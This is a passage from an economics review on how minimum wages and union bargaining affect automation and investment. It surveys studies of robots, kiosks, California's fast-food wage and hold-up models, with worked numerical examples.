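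Establishments with few computers and low revenue per worker increased their budgets most, which may affect whether the spending was wasteful. A machine that was worth buying only after the minimum wage rose can waste resources, like the $24 machine in the worked example. But the economist George Stigler suggested in 1946 that a minimum wage could shock managers into adopting better methods they had overlooked. Such technology would have been worth buying at the old wage, so it is not wasteful.

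### Patents for automation

A minimum wage could also encourage firms to invent new machines. In *The Effect of Labor Cost on Labor-Saving Innovation*, Nain and Wang (2021) identify automation patents by words such as "robot" and "mechanize". Their 2025 summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, covers federal and state minimum wage increases between 1987 and 2017. Firms' applications for automation patents grew more over the next two years in states with larger increases. Applications for other patents did not respond.

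Nain and Wang also find the link when they compare firms across state borders and when they use only federal minimum-wage increases. It is strongest in industries with many minimum-wage workers or routine jobs. Small manufacturing and information firms account for most of it. Few of these firms' inventors earn the minimum wage, but their factory workers may earn only slightly more, and their customers may employ minimum-wage workers.

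The study assigns each firm to the state where it is headquartered, but the firm may sell its machines all over the country, so the study would miss some of the effect of higher minimum wages in other states. Two years is also a short time to develop an invention, so some firms may have been patenting ideas they already had. The University of Zurich reports that its economists, in a separate study using European patents, also conclude that rising wages lead firms to develop more automation technology.

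An earlier version of the American study, *The Effect of Labor Cost on Innovation* (Nain and Wang, 2019), found that firms' innovative output fell after minimum wage increases, though it fell less at firms that developed labour-saving technology. Both versions suggest that minimum wages shift invention towards saving labour, but they differ on whether this increases total invention or only changes its composition. The difference matters for the argument that a wage floor could do good by correcting a shortage of new technology.

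Nain and Wang also report that, after minimum wage increases, a 10 per cent rise in automation patents was associated with a 1.6 percentage point fall in the share of jobs held by routine workers with no college education. This correlation does not show that the new inventions replaced those workers.

### When total investment falls

Gustafson and Kotter studied total investment by listed American companies, meaning spending on buildings and equipment, research, and purchases of other firms. A rise in the federal minimum wage affects only states whose own minimum is below the new federal level. They compared retail, restaurant and entertainment companies in those states with similar companies in other states, then subtracted the same difference for companies that employ few people relative to their assets. This subtraction removes the effect of local economic changes that affect both kinds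 of company.

They find that a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage cuts total investment by about 14 per cent in the following year. Companies offset about 30 per cent of the fall by leasing more, so they gave up or delayed about a tenth of their projects. The published version, *Higher Minimum Wages Reduce Capital Expenditures*, finds that capital spending falls mainly one to two years after an increase takes effect, with little effect in other industries.

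Their 2018 paper explains the result with a firm that uses one kind of labour and one kind of capital:

change in capital = −(change in labour) × f(KL) / f(KK)

Both changes are for a small rise in the wage. The term f(KL) is how much one more worker changes what an extra unit of capital produces, and f(KK) is how much one more unit of capital changes it. A higher wage reduces the amount of labour, and f(KK) is negative because each extra machine adds less than the last, so whether investment rises or falls depends on the sign of f(KL). For a new restaurant, f(KL) is positive because the restaurant is worth more if there are people to staff it, so investment falls. Investment rises for a machine that takes orders, because the machine is worth less if there are already people to take them, which makes f(KL) negative.

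Companies invest in both expansion and automation. Suppose a restaurant chain spends $9 million a year on new restaurants and $1 million on automation. After a minimum wage increase, it cuts spending on new restaurants by 20 per cent, to $7.2 million, and raises spending on automation by 40 per cent, to $1.4 million. Its total investment falls by 14 per cent, from $10 million to $8.6 million, even though it is automating faster.

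Gustafson and Kotter's other evidence fits this explanation. In border counties, a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage reduced growth in the number of shops, restaurants and entertainment venues by 0.6 percentage points. Their measure of investment does not separate automation from new branches, so it cannot show whether spending on automation rose. It also excludes leased equipment and technology bought as a service, and services make up about half of IT budgets in Dai and Qiu's data.

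Substitution should be easier to see in manufacturing, where firms open fewer branches and use more machinery. In *What Do Establishments Do When Wages Increase?*, Chen (2019) uses changes in state minimum wages to estimate how American factories respond to higher pay. When the hourly wage of production workers rises by 1 per cent, factories cut these workers' hours by 0.7 per cent and spend 2.7 per cent more on machinery and equipment.

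Bharath, Cho and Hertzel, in *The Dynamics of Labor Market Frictions, Input Substitution, and Corporate Investment*, find that minimum wage increases sharply reduced American companies' total capital spending before 2000 but have had almost no effect since. The change was greatest in industries with many routine jobs, and among companies that could move work to China or were based in states that weakened unions. The economists conclude that companies can now more easily replace local workers with machines or with workers abroad.

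This would help explain why studies of different periods disagree. But automation, offshoring and the decline of unions happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Zero effect on total spending could also mean that companies still cut back on new branches but now spend the money on machines.

### A very large increase in Hungary

Hungary's minimum wage increase was large and lasting, so firms had more reason to respond to it than to a small increase that inflation would soon erode. The government raised the minimum from 25,500 forints a month in 2000 to 50,000 in 2002, or from about 35 to 55 per cent of the median wage. Harasztosi and Lindner (2019), in *Who Pays for the Minimum Wage?*, followed Hungarian firms for four years after the increase began.

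Harasztosi and Lindner find that firms substituted capital for labour and greatly increased their capital stock. Most of this growth was in existing firms. They point out that this does not fit the putty-clay model, in which existing firms are slow to change their equipment. They think the minimum wage rose so much that firms could not wait to make the change.

Even so, few people lost their jobs. After four years, employment at firms that had employed only minimum-wage workers had fallen by 10 per cent relative to firms that had employed none, while their average pay had risen by 54 per cent more. The own-wage elasticity of employment, the percentage change in employment for each 1 per cent rise in pay caused by the policy, was −0.18.

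Job losses stayed small partly because capital was a small part of firms' costs. Harasztosi and Lindner estimate that when low-wage labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital, firms raise the ratio of capital to such labour by 3.35 per cent. This is a strong response, but capital made up only about 8 per cent of an average firm's costs, while materials and services made up 74 per cent. Firms hardly replaced workers with materials. Customers paid about three-quarters of the cost of the minimum wage increase through higher prices, and owners paid the rest through lower profits.

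Jobs were less secure in industries that faced foreign competition, because the scale effect was stronger there. Exporters lost about 3.6 per cent of their sales for each 1 per cent rise in their prices, because foreign rivals did not have to pay the Hungarian minimum wage. Firms that served only local customers could raise prices with almost no loss of sales, since their rivals had to raise theirs too.

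### Why the estimates differ

The next table puts four of the results on a common scale. Dai and Qiu's figure is based on the assumption that the effect is proportional to the size of the minimum wage increase.

| Study | Outcome | Change for a 10 per cent higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Robot adoption by American single-plant manufacturers | +8% |
| Fan and colleagues | Robot adoption by Chinese firms, 2008–2012 | +58% |
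| Dai and Qiu | IT budgets of American shops, hotels and restaurants | about +19% |
| Gustafson and Kotter | Total investment by listed American retail, restaurant and entertainment companies | −14% |

Much of the conflict between the last two rows comes from what the researchers measured. The studies cover similar industries, but one measures total investment, which includes new branches that need staff, while the other measures IT budgets, which cover technology that may replace staff. The studies also cover different companies. Dai and Qiu find that IT budgets rose mainly in firms with 50 to 499 employees and much less in larger ones, while the other study covers listed companies, which are mostly large.

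Much of the gap between China and the United States arises because even a small change is large relative to an average of 0.19 per cent. But the difference between the two periods within China comes from one study that used a single method and kind of data, so it more likely reflects a change in the economy. The same is true of the change in American investment around 2000 and the contrast between exporters and local services in Hungary.

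It is harder to explain why capital rose in Hungary but investment fell among American retailers and restaurants. Local customers in Hungary kept buying when prices rose, and the American firms also served local customers. One likely reason for the difference is that Gustafson and Kotter look mainly at the first two years, and they say they cannot rule out substitution later. Hungarian firms also faced a larger minimum wage increase and had more reason to expect it to last.

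The effect of firm size seems to depend on the technology. In Turkey the largest firms responded most, but in the American IT data medium-sized firms did. Fixed costs may explain the difference. Ordinary business software costs much less to install than a robot, and the largest firms probably had it before the minimum wage rose, so the increase would mainly affect medium-sized firms' decisions to adopt it.

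These results do not show whether a modest minimum wage reduces automation where employers have power over pay. The increases in robot adoption in the United States and China suggest that such cases are not typical, but they could still exist when adoption rises on average. In Turkey, the minimum wage led to more robot imports in industries where many firms compete for customers than in industries where a few firms dominate sales. This comparison does not test employer power in the labour market, because a firm with few rivals for its customers may still compete with many other employers for its workers.

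## Evidence on minimum wages in restaurants and other low-paid work

Few restaurants use robots, so economists have mostly inferred automation in low-paid work from changes in jobs. In American data, a higher minimum wage slightly reduces the share of less educated workers who do routine jobs. More direct evidence comes from McDonald's restaurants, which did not install ordering kiosks any faster where minimum wages rose. California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food chains has led to a long dispute about jobs, but that dispute relies mainly on job counts, which contain no information on machines.

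### Routine jobs after a minimum wage increase

Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, studied Americans with no education beyond high school from 1980 to 2015. They treat a job as automatable if its occupation scores highly on an index of routine work:

routine task intensity = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

R, M and A measure how much routine, manual and abstract work the occupation involves. Routine tasks follow a fixed sequence that a programmer can write as rules. Manual tasks, such as driving a taxi, require people to react to changing surroundings, and abstract tasks require judgement. Machinists and typesetters score highly on the index, while bus drivers score low. Lordan and Neumark count the highest-scoring third of less educated workers' jobs as automatable.

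A 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage lowers the automatable share of these workers' jobs by 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 30 per cent. The minimum wage averaged $6.77 an hour over the period, in 2015 prices, so a $1 increase lowers the share by about 0.43 points, or roughly one job in 230.

The effect was largest in manufacturing, where a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage lowered the share of these workers' jobs that were automatable by 0.73 percentage points, from an average of 41 per cent. Within manufacturing, the share fell most among workers aged 40 and over. Across all industries, it fell by 0.78 points among women and by about a tenth as much among men, who already held far fewer automatable jobs. The fall among Black workers was more than twice as large as among white workers. In retail, where the share averaged 40 per cent, the estimated effect was small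 and not statistically significant.

Factory workers often earn well above the minimum wage, but Lordan and Neumark found the losses only in the lowest-paid third of factory occupations, which consists mostly of machine operators. They found almost no effect in the best-paid third. A general decline in manufacturing would probably have reduced routine jobs in both groups, so this pattern suggests that the minimum wage caused the losses.

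Lordan and Neumark also followed individuals from one year to the next, comparing people in automatable jobs with others in the same area. After a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage, the chance that someone in an automatable job was out of work a year later rose by about 0.01 percentage points. The chance that they had lost their job or moved to a different occupation or industry rose by 0.21 points. Nearly all the people affected therefore found other work, often in retail or services. Those who stayed employed worked about ten minutes less a week.

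Prospects improved for better educated workers in the same industries, as one would expect if firms bought machines and needed people to maintain them. Better educated workers over 40 did not benefit.

Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan (2019), in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs*, studied minimum wage increases between 1999 and 2009. They found that employment fell in cognitively routine jobs, such as working a till, but not in manually routine ones, such as packing boxes. Growth in other low-paid jobs offset most of the loss, so the average low-paid worker was about as likely to have a job as before. But people who had held the cognitively routine jobs fell behind other low-paid workers in pay.

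Both studies find that minimum wages change which jobs people do much more than how many people work. They differ somewhat on which kinds of work are affected. Software can take an order more easily than a robot can pack a bag, which would explain Aaronson and Phelan's result, but much of the routine work in the factories Lordan and Neumark studied was manual.

### Why fewer routine jobs need not mean more machines

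Neither study observed any machines. Both assume that if routine jobs disappear when labour becomes more expensive, machines probably took them over. But the jobs could disappear for several other reasons.

The automatable share of jobs can fall even if nobody in an automatable job is displaced. If 30 of every 100 jobs are automatable and one new job appears that is not, the share falls from 30 to 29.7 per cent, almost exactly the estimated effect of a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the data on individuals show that people in automatable jobs did leave them more often.

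Routine work is also easier to send abroad, because rules written to automate a task can also be used to explain it to a foreign supplier. Lordan and Neumark find larger effects when they restrict their data to 1995–2016. They suggest automation had become easier, but so had importing from China.

Technology can do part of a job and leave the rest to customers, as with the self-service petrol stations and cash machines that Lordan and Neumark mention. This counts as automation in the sense used here if a machine takes the payment, but less so if customers only fill their own tanks.

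The timing of the losses is another reason for doubt. The share of automatable jobs falls within about two years of a minimum wage increase, and Lordan and Neumark find no further effect after that, so they conclude that firms invest in technology fairly quickly. In the putty-clay models, however, the immediate losses come mainly from lower sales, and machines replace workers only later. A quick fall in routine jobs that then stops could therefore mean that factories with many low-paid machine operators lost customers. Lordan and Neumark get similar results when they compare jobs within broad industries, but this does not rule out lost sales, because they treat manufacturing as a single industry, and a clothing factory may lose sales while a chemical plant does not.

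The index also reflects what machines could do when researchers devised it. It classes taxi driving as hard to automate, for example, although Lordan and Neumark name it as a job that machines may soon take over. An employer who automates such work reduces the number of jobs that the index counts as hard to automate.

### Ordering kiosks at McDonald's

A touch-screen ordering kiosk takes over one identifiable task, so it is a better test than an index of occupations. In *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2022) surveyed most American McDonald's restaurants by telephone every year from 2016 to 2020. They asked about the pay of basic crew, the price of a Big Mac and, from 2017, whether customers could order on a touch screen. The share of restaurants with touch screens rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 73 per cent in 2020. Almost half the restaurants paid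 their basic crew exactly the minimum wage in 2016, so they had good reason to respond when the minimum rose.

Ashenfelter and Jurajda used difference-in-differences to test whether restaurants installed touch screens sooner where the minimum wage had gone up. They found instead that a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage lowered the chance that a restaurant without touch screens would introduce them in a given year by about 1.7 percentage points. The estimate is only just significant at the 5 per cent level and is based on state, not local, minimum wages.

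They also compared 2020 with 2010, when they assume no McDonald's had kiosks, and found a precisely estimated effect of almost exactly zero. In places that had their own local minimum wage by 2020, the average minimum rose by 76 per cent over the decade, from $7.90 to $13.90. Even at the upper end of the Ashenfelter and Jurajda confidence interval, an increase that large would have added only about 3 percentage points to the share of restaurants with kiosks.

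The restaurants responded mainly by raising prices. For each 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage, basic crew pay rose by about 7 per cent and the price of a Big Mac by 1.4 per cent, which was enough to cover all or most of the extra labour cost. Openings and closures did not change, unlike at the restaurants that Aaronson, French and colleagues studied. Restaurants that raise prices still have a reason to automate, because if a kiosk is cheaper than a cashier, installing it increases profit whatever the price of a burger.

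The result may reflect how a chain makes decisions more than how wages affect those decisions. Suppose a chain has 1,000 restaurants. Each year, kiosks would save each restaurant 2,000 hours of work and cost it $14,000, and the chain would spend $4 million on software for the whole system. If every restaurant pays $8 an hour, each would gain $2,000 a year from kiosks. The total gain of $2 million would not cover the software, so the chain does not install them.

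Now suppose half the restaurants have to pay $12 an hour. Each of these would gain $10,000, or $5 million in total, and the other half would still gain $1 million. The chain pays for the software and installs kiosks everywhere, because even the restaurants that pay $8 gain from them. The minimum wage caused the entire roll-out, but a researcher comparing the two halves would find no effect.

In the McDonald's data, company-owned restaurants adopted touch screens at about the same pace as independently owned franchises. This is some sign that the chain planned the roll-out centrally. Such a plan could also explain the puzzling negative estimate, if the chain happened to begin in states where minimum wages were not rising.

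The survey therefore gives good evidence that individual McDonald's restaurants did not adopt kiosks in response to the minimum wage they faced. It cannot show whether rising wages across the country led the chain to introduce kiosks. Ashenfelter and Jurajda also did not measure staffing, so their data do not show whether restaurants with kiosks employed fewer people or moved cashiers to the kitchen.

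### California's $20 fast-food wage

On 1 April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. The law covers restaurants with little or no table service, where customers pay before they eat (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New $20 Minimum Wage Requirement for California Fast Food Workers*, 2024). It applies only to chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. The state exempted restaurants in airports, hotels, theme parks and some other venues (AALRR, 2024). According to the news organisation Capital & Main (2026), the law covers about 525,000 of California's 750,000 fast-food workers.

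The minimum rose by 25 per cent, but average pay rose by much less because many workers already earned more than $16 and cities such as San Francisco had higher minimums. Dube estimates that average fast-food pay rose by about 7 per cent. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, estimate an increase of about 11 per cent for workers the law covers. The two estimates are compatible. If pay rose by 11 per cent for the 70 per cent of workers at covered chains and not at all for the rest, the average increase would be 7.7 per cent.

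Job applications and turnover suggest that the law created a wage wedge. UC Santa Cruz's *Exploring the potential impacts of California’s minimum wage for fast food workers* (2026) reports that a group of more than 50 Burger King restaurants received five times as many job applications in August 2024 as a year earlier. Dube's estimates imply that the rate at which workers left fast-food jobs fell by 12 to 29 per cent. People apply for jobs and stay in them when the pay is better than they could get elsewhere. If the fall in departures reflects monopsony, some of the new wedge replaced the gap that employer power had created. Lower turnover also saves restaurants money on hiring and training, so the cost of a worker rose by less than the wage.

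### How many jobs did California lose?

Economists often report the effect on jobs as an own-wage elasticity so that they can compare laws that raise pay by different amounts. If pay rises by 7 per cent and employment falls by 3.5 per cent, the elasticity is −0.5, and the workers as a group still earn about 3 per cent more. At an elasticity of about −1, the lost jobs would cancel out the gain in pay.

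Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, use two official data sources. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) counts jobs from employers' payroll records, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) also track people as they join and leave employers. One year after the minimum wage took effect, fast-food employment was 3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been in the QCEW, and 1.5 per cent lower in the QWI. After two years, both sources show a loss of about 3.5 per cent.

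Dube uses the same two sources and finds smaller effects. Ordinary difference-in-differences with the QCEW gives an own-wage elasticity of −0.19, which means a loss of about 1.3 per cent of jobs. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to places where fast-food employment followed a similar path to California's before the law, gives −0.04. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the elasticity ranges from −0.29 to +0.26.

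The choice of comparison matters because nobody can observe what would have happened in California without the law. Suppose fast-food employment fell by 1 per cent in California and grew by 2 per cent on average in all other states. A simple comparison gives a loss of 3 per cent. But if employment fell by 0.7 per cent in the states that had most resembled California, comparison with those states gives a loss of only 0.3 per cent. In their first version, Clemens and colleagues adjusted for California's earlier trend, which made the estimated loss larger. Dube's reweighting addresses the same problem but makes the estimated loss smaller. Which adjustment is right depends on whether California's earlier growth would have continued.

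In a summary for the Cato Institute, Clemens and colleagues estimate that employment also fell by 1.55 to 2.75 per cent in Californian restaurants with table service, which the law did not cover. They suggest that these restaurants had more trouble finding staff once fast-food chains paid $20, or that they expected a similar law for themselves. Another possibility is that Californian restaurants were doing badly for other reasons, which would probably explain some of the fast-food job losses too. Dube finds that the effects on pay and departures were concentrated among large employers covered by the law, with little spillover to others.

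A fall in turnover may also make the job loss look larger than it was. Payroll counts include everyone paid during a pay period, so if one worker leaves and another takes over within that period, the same position can count twice. When fewer workers leave, the count can therefore fall even if the restaurant has as many positions as before. Dube thinks lower turnover helps to explain why the QCEW estimates are more negative.

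The argument continues. Clemens and colleagues discuss Dube's results in the latest version of their paper and again in *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, October 2026). A synthetic control is a weighted mix of other places, chosen to match California before the law. Many mixes can match it about equally well, so an estimate is more convincing if it changes little from one mix to another.

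*We've Got You Covered* (Melo, Neumark and colleagues, 2026) uses data on individual establishments, which can separate restaurants that the law covers from those it does not. Industry totals mix the two. If the 3.5 per cent loss occurred entirely at covered chains, for example, those chains lost about 5 per cent of their jobs.

Two other studies estimate staffing from mobile phone locations, counting a phone that stays in a restaurant for more than four hours as a worker's. Reich and Sosinskiy find no fall in employment. Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can’t Wait*, looks at counties without their own minimum wage and finds that staff on site fell by 8 per cent at covered fast-food outlets compared with table-service restaurants and shops. The four-hour cut-off can overstate job losses if managers shorten shifts, because an employee whose shift goes from five hours to three and a half is no longer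 counted but still has a job.

The table gives the main estimates in both forms. The conversions use a 7 per cent increase in pay, except for Pandit's estimate, which uses 11 per cent because it covers only the chains subject to the law.

| Study | Data | Change in employment | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues | QCEW, after one year | −3.0% | about −0.4 |
| Clemens and colleagues | QWI, after one year | −1.5% | about −0.2 |
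| Clemens and colleagues | Both sources, after two years | about −3.5% | about −0.5 |
| Dube | QCEW, ordinary comparison | about −1.3% | −0.19 |
| Dube | QCEW, reweighted comparison | about −0.3% | −0.04 |
| Pandit | Phone locations | −8% | about −0.7 |

Apart from Pandit's, these estimates range from almost no job loss to a modest loss. For comparison, Dube finds a median elasticity of −0.02 across 27 state minimum wage increases since 2010, and the Hungarian increase described earlier had an elasticity of −0.18. Clemens and colleagues' two-year figure suggests that a very high minimum reduces employment more than a moderate one does, but Dube's reweighted figure suggests that this one did not.

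### Did machines take the jobs?

Payroll records, price indices and phone location data do not show whether a restaurant has a kiosk, so economists have tried to estimate how many jobs would have been lost through lower sales alone, and whether automation could explain any further losses.

Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, find that restaurant prices in four Californian metropolitan areas rose by 3.3 to 3.6 per cent relative to 17 areas elsewhere. Grocery prices showed no such difference. The economist Alex Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) that Clemens and colleagues combine this with earlier research on how much less people buy when restaurant prices rise. They estimate that fast-food sales fell by about 4 per cent, slightly more than their initial estimate of the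 fall in jobs. Tabarrok concludes that the jobs were lost because of higher prices rather than because robots replaced workers, at least for now.

The calculation is uncertain. Clemens and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent increase in price reduces sales by 0.8 per cent, so fast-food prices must have risen by about 5 per cent for sales to fall by 4 per cent. But labour makes up roughly 30 per cent of fast-food restaurants' costs, so a 7 per cent increase in pay would raise costs by only about 2 per cent. Either restaurants raised prices by more than twice the direct cost of the law, or other things pushed prices up too. Clemens and colleagues think the increase partly reflects higher prices at table-service restaurants and changes in how fast-food restaurants make and serve food.

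If prices rose by 2 per cent, in line with costs, sales would have fallen by 1.6 per cent. That would explain only about half of a 3.5 per cent loss of jobs. The rest would have to come from kiosks, shorter opening hours or harder-working staff. Reich and Sosinskiy estimate an even smaller price increase, of 1.5 per cent, from menus on the delivery service DoorDash. But they also find no loss of jobs, so their figures leave none to attribute to automation. Estimates of automation therefore depend on the size of the price increase and the job loss, both of which are disputed, and small errors in either would change the result.

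Restaurant owners do mention automation in interviews. Stephen Owen, an economics lecturer at UC Santa Cruz, and a team of students spoke to owners and managers of more than 100 fast-food outlets, which CalMatters (2026) says were in Santa Cruz and the Central Valley. *Let Them Eat Big Macs®, Crunchwraps®, and Whoppers®* (Owen, Ripley-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), an early version of this work, covered only the city of Santa Cruz. The Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell franchises the team examined had all invested in ordering kiosks, and some were testing AI voice ordering and automated dishwashing. Owen accepts that some of this would have happened anyway but argues that the higher wage sped it up.

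The researchers also saw business records. At 18 McDonald's restaurants in the Central Valley, total hours worked fell by almost 12 per cent in the year after the law took effect, the equivalent of 62 full-time jobs. Some coastal Burger King restaurants cut shift work by 21 per cent between October 2023 and October 2024, then restored part of it. These cuts are much larger than the estimated falls in employment. Restaurants may have reduced hours more than jobs, which official job counts would miss, or the owners who shared their records may have cut the most.

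Capital & Main quotes Reich's objection that the study has no control group and did not check owners' accounts against interviews with workers or government data. The objection is especially strong for kiosks, because almost three-quarters of American McDonald's restaurants already had them in 2020, four years before the law. Finding them in California in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the law led to their use. Owners who dislike the law also have a reason to blame it for investments they had already planned. The interviews can show which tasks restaurants are trying to automate, but not how much of this the $20 wage caused.

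A better test would use the dates when chains installed kiosks. Researchers could compare covered restaurants in California with restaurants of the same chains in other states, which use much the same equipment and menus. If the chains sped up installation only in California, the wage would be the likely reason. But as at McDonald's, the comparison would miss any decision to install kiosks everywhere because California had become so expensive.

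### Ordering machines in South Korea

The share of South Korean restaurants with ordering machines rose from 4.5 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the minimum wage rose by 15 per cent, from 8,720 to 10,030 won an hour. The higher minimum wage may have led restaurants to adopt the machines, but the timing alone is not enough to establish this.

But consumer prices in South Korea rose by about 14 per cent in those years, so the minimum wage hardly changed after inflation. Kiosks could still have become a better bargain by getting cheaper or easier to use, but that would have happened even with a constant minimum wage. The pandemic gave restaurants another reason to install them, because customers wanted to avoid contact with staff.

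Restaurants may have responded late to earlier increases. The minimum wage rose by 29 per cent between 2017 and 2019, and a restaurant that had just bought a new till might have waited several years before replacing it with a kiosk. The trend since 2021 is consistent with such a delay, but it would look much the same if restaurants had ignored the minimum wage and waited for better machines.

South Korea also has a single national minimum wage, so researchers cannot compare its restaurants with those in a neighbouring region where the minimum is lower. They could instead compare restaurants by how many of their staff earned the minimum before it rose, as Akgunduz and co-authors did for Turkish manufacturers. They would also need to follow each restaurant's staffing over time, because comparing restaurants with and without kiosks could make it seem that the machines create jobs. A busy restaurant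 may buy a kiosk and hire another cook in the same month, while a failing one does neither.

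## How bargaining power and job protection affect investment in machines

A minimum wage sets pay by law but lets the firm decide how to respond. A union that negotiates pay can also negotiate over staffing and machines, so a high union wage does not always lead to automation. Stronger bargaining power speeds up automation if the two sides negotiate only pay and the firm then chooses its own equipment. It can slow automation if they agree to keep jobs that the firm would otherwise automate, or if workers can claim a share of the returns from a new machine.

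### Bargaining over pay alone, or over pay and jobs

Nickell and Andrews (1983), in *Unions, Real Wages and Employment in Britain 1951-79*, used a right-to-manage bargaining model, in which the union and the firm agree on pay and the firm alone then chooses staffing and machines. In the worked example, the firm would agree to the $27 wage and then buy the $24 machine. If a stronger union won $29, machines that cost between $27 and $29 would also become profitable.

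*Wage Bargaining and Employment* (McDonald and Solow, 1981) studies efficient bargaining, in which a firm and its workers settle pay and staffing together and leave no joint gain unused. Suppose a worker could earn $20 an hour elsewhere and a machine could do the same job for $24 an hour. Keeping the worker is then worth $4 an hour to the two sides jointly, and any wage between $20 and $24 leaves both better off than if the firm automates. Bargaining power affects where in this range the wage ends up, but the firm keeps the worker either way.

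A machine can still replace a worker under efficient bargaining. If the machine costs $18, the firm gains more from it than the worker loses, so both sides could agree to the purchase.

Efficient bargaining would also correct the shortage of workers in high-rent tasks. The firm would keep hiring until the last worker hired added only as much value as they could earn elsewhere, at least if workers care only about their total income.

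### Why the two sides may not reach a deal

The deal is harder to reach when one agreement covers many workers. Suppose 100 people earn $27 an hour and the firm could replace ten of them with machines that cost $24 an hour. The union offers to accept a pay cut of 50 cents an hour for everyone if the firm keeps all 100.

| Outcome | Firm's total cost per hour | Workers' total earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
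| Pay stays at $27 and the firm automates ten jobs | $2,670 | $2,630 |
| Pay falls to $26.50 and all 100 keep their jobs | $2,650 | $2,650 |

The workers' earnings in the first row include the $20 an hour that each of the ten displaced workers earns elsewhere. Both sides gain $20 from the deal, but several things can prevent it.

The firm may break its promise on staffing, because once pay has fallen to $26.50, it can save another $2.50 an hour on each of the ten jobs by buying the machines. The union will accept the pay cut only if it can enforce that promise.

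Some workers may also lose from the deal. If nobody knows which ten jobs are at risk, each worker has a one-in-ten chance of losing $7 an hour, so it is worth giving up 50 cents to avoid that risk. If everyone knows that the ten newest workers would lose their jobs, the other 90 would gain nothing by giving up 50 cents, and they have enough votes to reject the deal.

A pay cut for only the ten threatened workers would solve that problem, but many unions insist on a uniform pay scale. Without a promise on staffing, the union would have to accept less than $24 for everyone to save the ten jobs, which would cost the workers far more than losing those jobs.

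Workers may also doubt that the machine exists, because a firm with no plans to automate can gain by claiming it will soon. Workers who cannot check what the machine costs may refuse a deal that would have helped them.

A fixed promise on staffing is risky for the firm as well, because its sales may fall. Hall and Lilien (1979), in *Efficient Wage Bargains Under Uncertain Supply and Demand*, observe that union agreements rarely depend on outside events other than the cost of living, and give employers wide discretion over employment when demand changes unexpectedly. An agreement could preserve that discretion and still prevent wasteful automation. The firm could pay the workers a fixed $650 an hour as a group, plus $20 for each hour worked. With all 100 at work, the total would be the same $2,650. Replacing one of them would save only $20, so the firm would have no reason to buy a $24 machine.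 But it would still have to pay the $650 an hour in a bad year.

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, notes that unions and firms rarely bargain over employment. In Germany, most union agreements cover a whole industry in a region, so they can hardly set how many people each firm should employ. Tests of the two models have given mixed results. Studies have repeatedly found that the value added by the last worker hired differs from what workers could earn elsewhere, which conflicts with the simplest version of efficient bargaining.

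Some agreements set the crew size, which is the number of workers for each machine. McDonald and Solow suggested that bargaining over pay and crew size might come close to an efficient bargain. Clark (1990), in *Efficient Bargains and the McDonald-Solow Conjecture*, showed that this is not true in general. For example, a rule that each machine must have two operators still lets the firm choose how many machines to run.

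A union may instead try to block the technology. Lommerud and Straume (2008), in *Employment Protection versus Flexicurity*, model a union that sets pay and can veto a technology that raises output per worker. In their model, the union vetoes the technology if it cares mainly about jobs and accepts it if it cares more about pay.

Suppose that, in their model, workers could earn $20 an hour elsewhere and the union tries to maximise its members' total pay above that level. The firm employs 100 people at $30 an hour. If a new technology doubles output per worker, the union raises pay to $50 an hour and employment falls to 75. The workers' total pay above $20 an hour rises from $1,000 to $2,250 an hour, so this union accepts the technology. A union that cared only about the number of jobs would refuse it. In this model, the workers who keep their jobs share in the gains because they operate the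 new equipment. A union would not have that reason to accept a machine that replaced all the workers.

### When workers can capture the return on a machine

Bargaining can also discourage investment through hold-up, in which workers capture part of the return on an investment once the firm can no longer recover its cost. Suppose a machine costs 100, has no resale value and returns 130 after the firm pays the machine's operators what they could earn elsewhere, for a gain of 30.

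Once the firm has bought the machine, however, it cannot recover the 100 it paid. The operators can threaten to stop work unless they get a share of the whole 130. If they get half, the firm is left with 65 and loses 35 on the machine. A firm that expects this does not invest, so neither it nor the workers gain anything.

Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed that firms invest less when a union has any power and the two sides cannot make a binding contract. If a machine costs 100 and returns 130, a binding contract would let them agree before the purchase to share only the gain of 30. An equal split would give the workers 15 and the firm 115, which is more than the machine costs, so the firm would invest.

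Resale value also protects the firm, because the firm can threaten to sell the machine. If the machine would sell for 80, the two sides bargain only over the extra 50 they can earn by running it. The firm gets 80 plus half of 50, or 105, and invests. In this example, the firm breaks even at a resale value of 70.

Grout found that, without a binding contract, a firm behaves as if capital cost more than its purchase price. In the example, the machine must return at least

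(p − β × s) / (1 − β)

where p is the purchase price, s is the resale value and β (beta) is the workers' share. For a machine that costs 100, this gives the following minimum returns.

| Workers' share | No resale value | Resale value of 70 | Resale value of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 103 | 100 |
| 25% | 133 | 110 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 130 | 100 |

Hold-up therefore matters most for equipment that a firm cannot easily sell, such as a production line built for one factory, and much less for equipment that another firm would buy, such as a standard forklift.

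A weak union may still prefer no binding contract. If workers capture only 10 per cent, they get 13 from the machine, compared with 3 under a contract that gives them 10 per cent of the gain. The firm keeps 117 and still invests. But if their share is above about 23 per cent, the firm does not buy the machine, and the workers would do better with the contract. Grout likewise finds a critical level of power above which a union is worse off without binding contracts.

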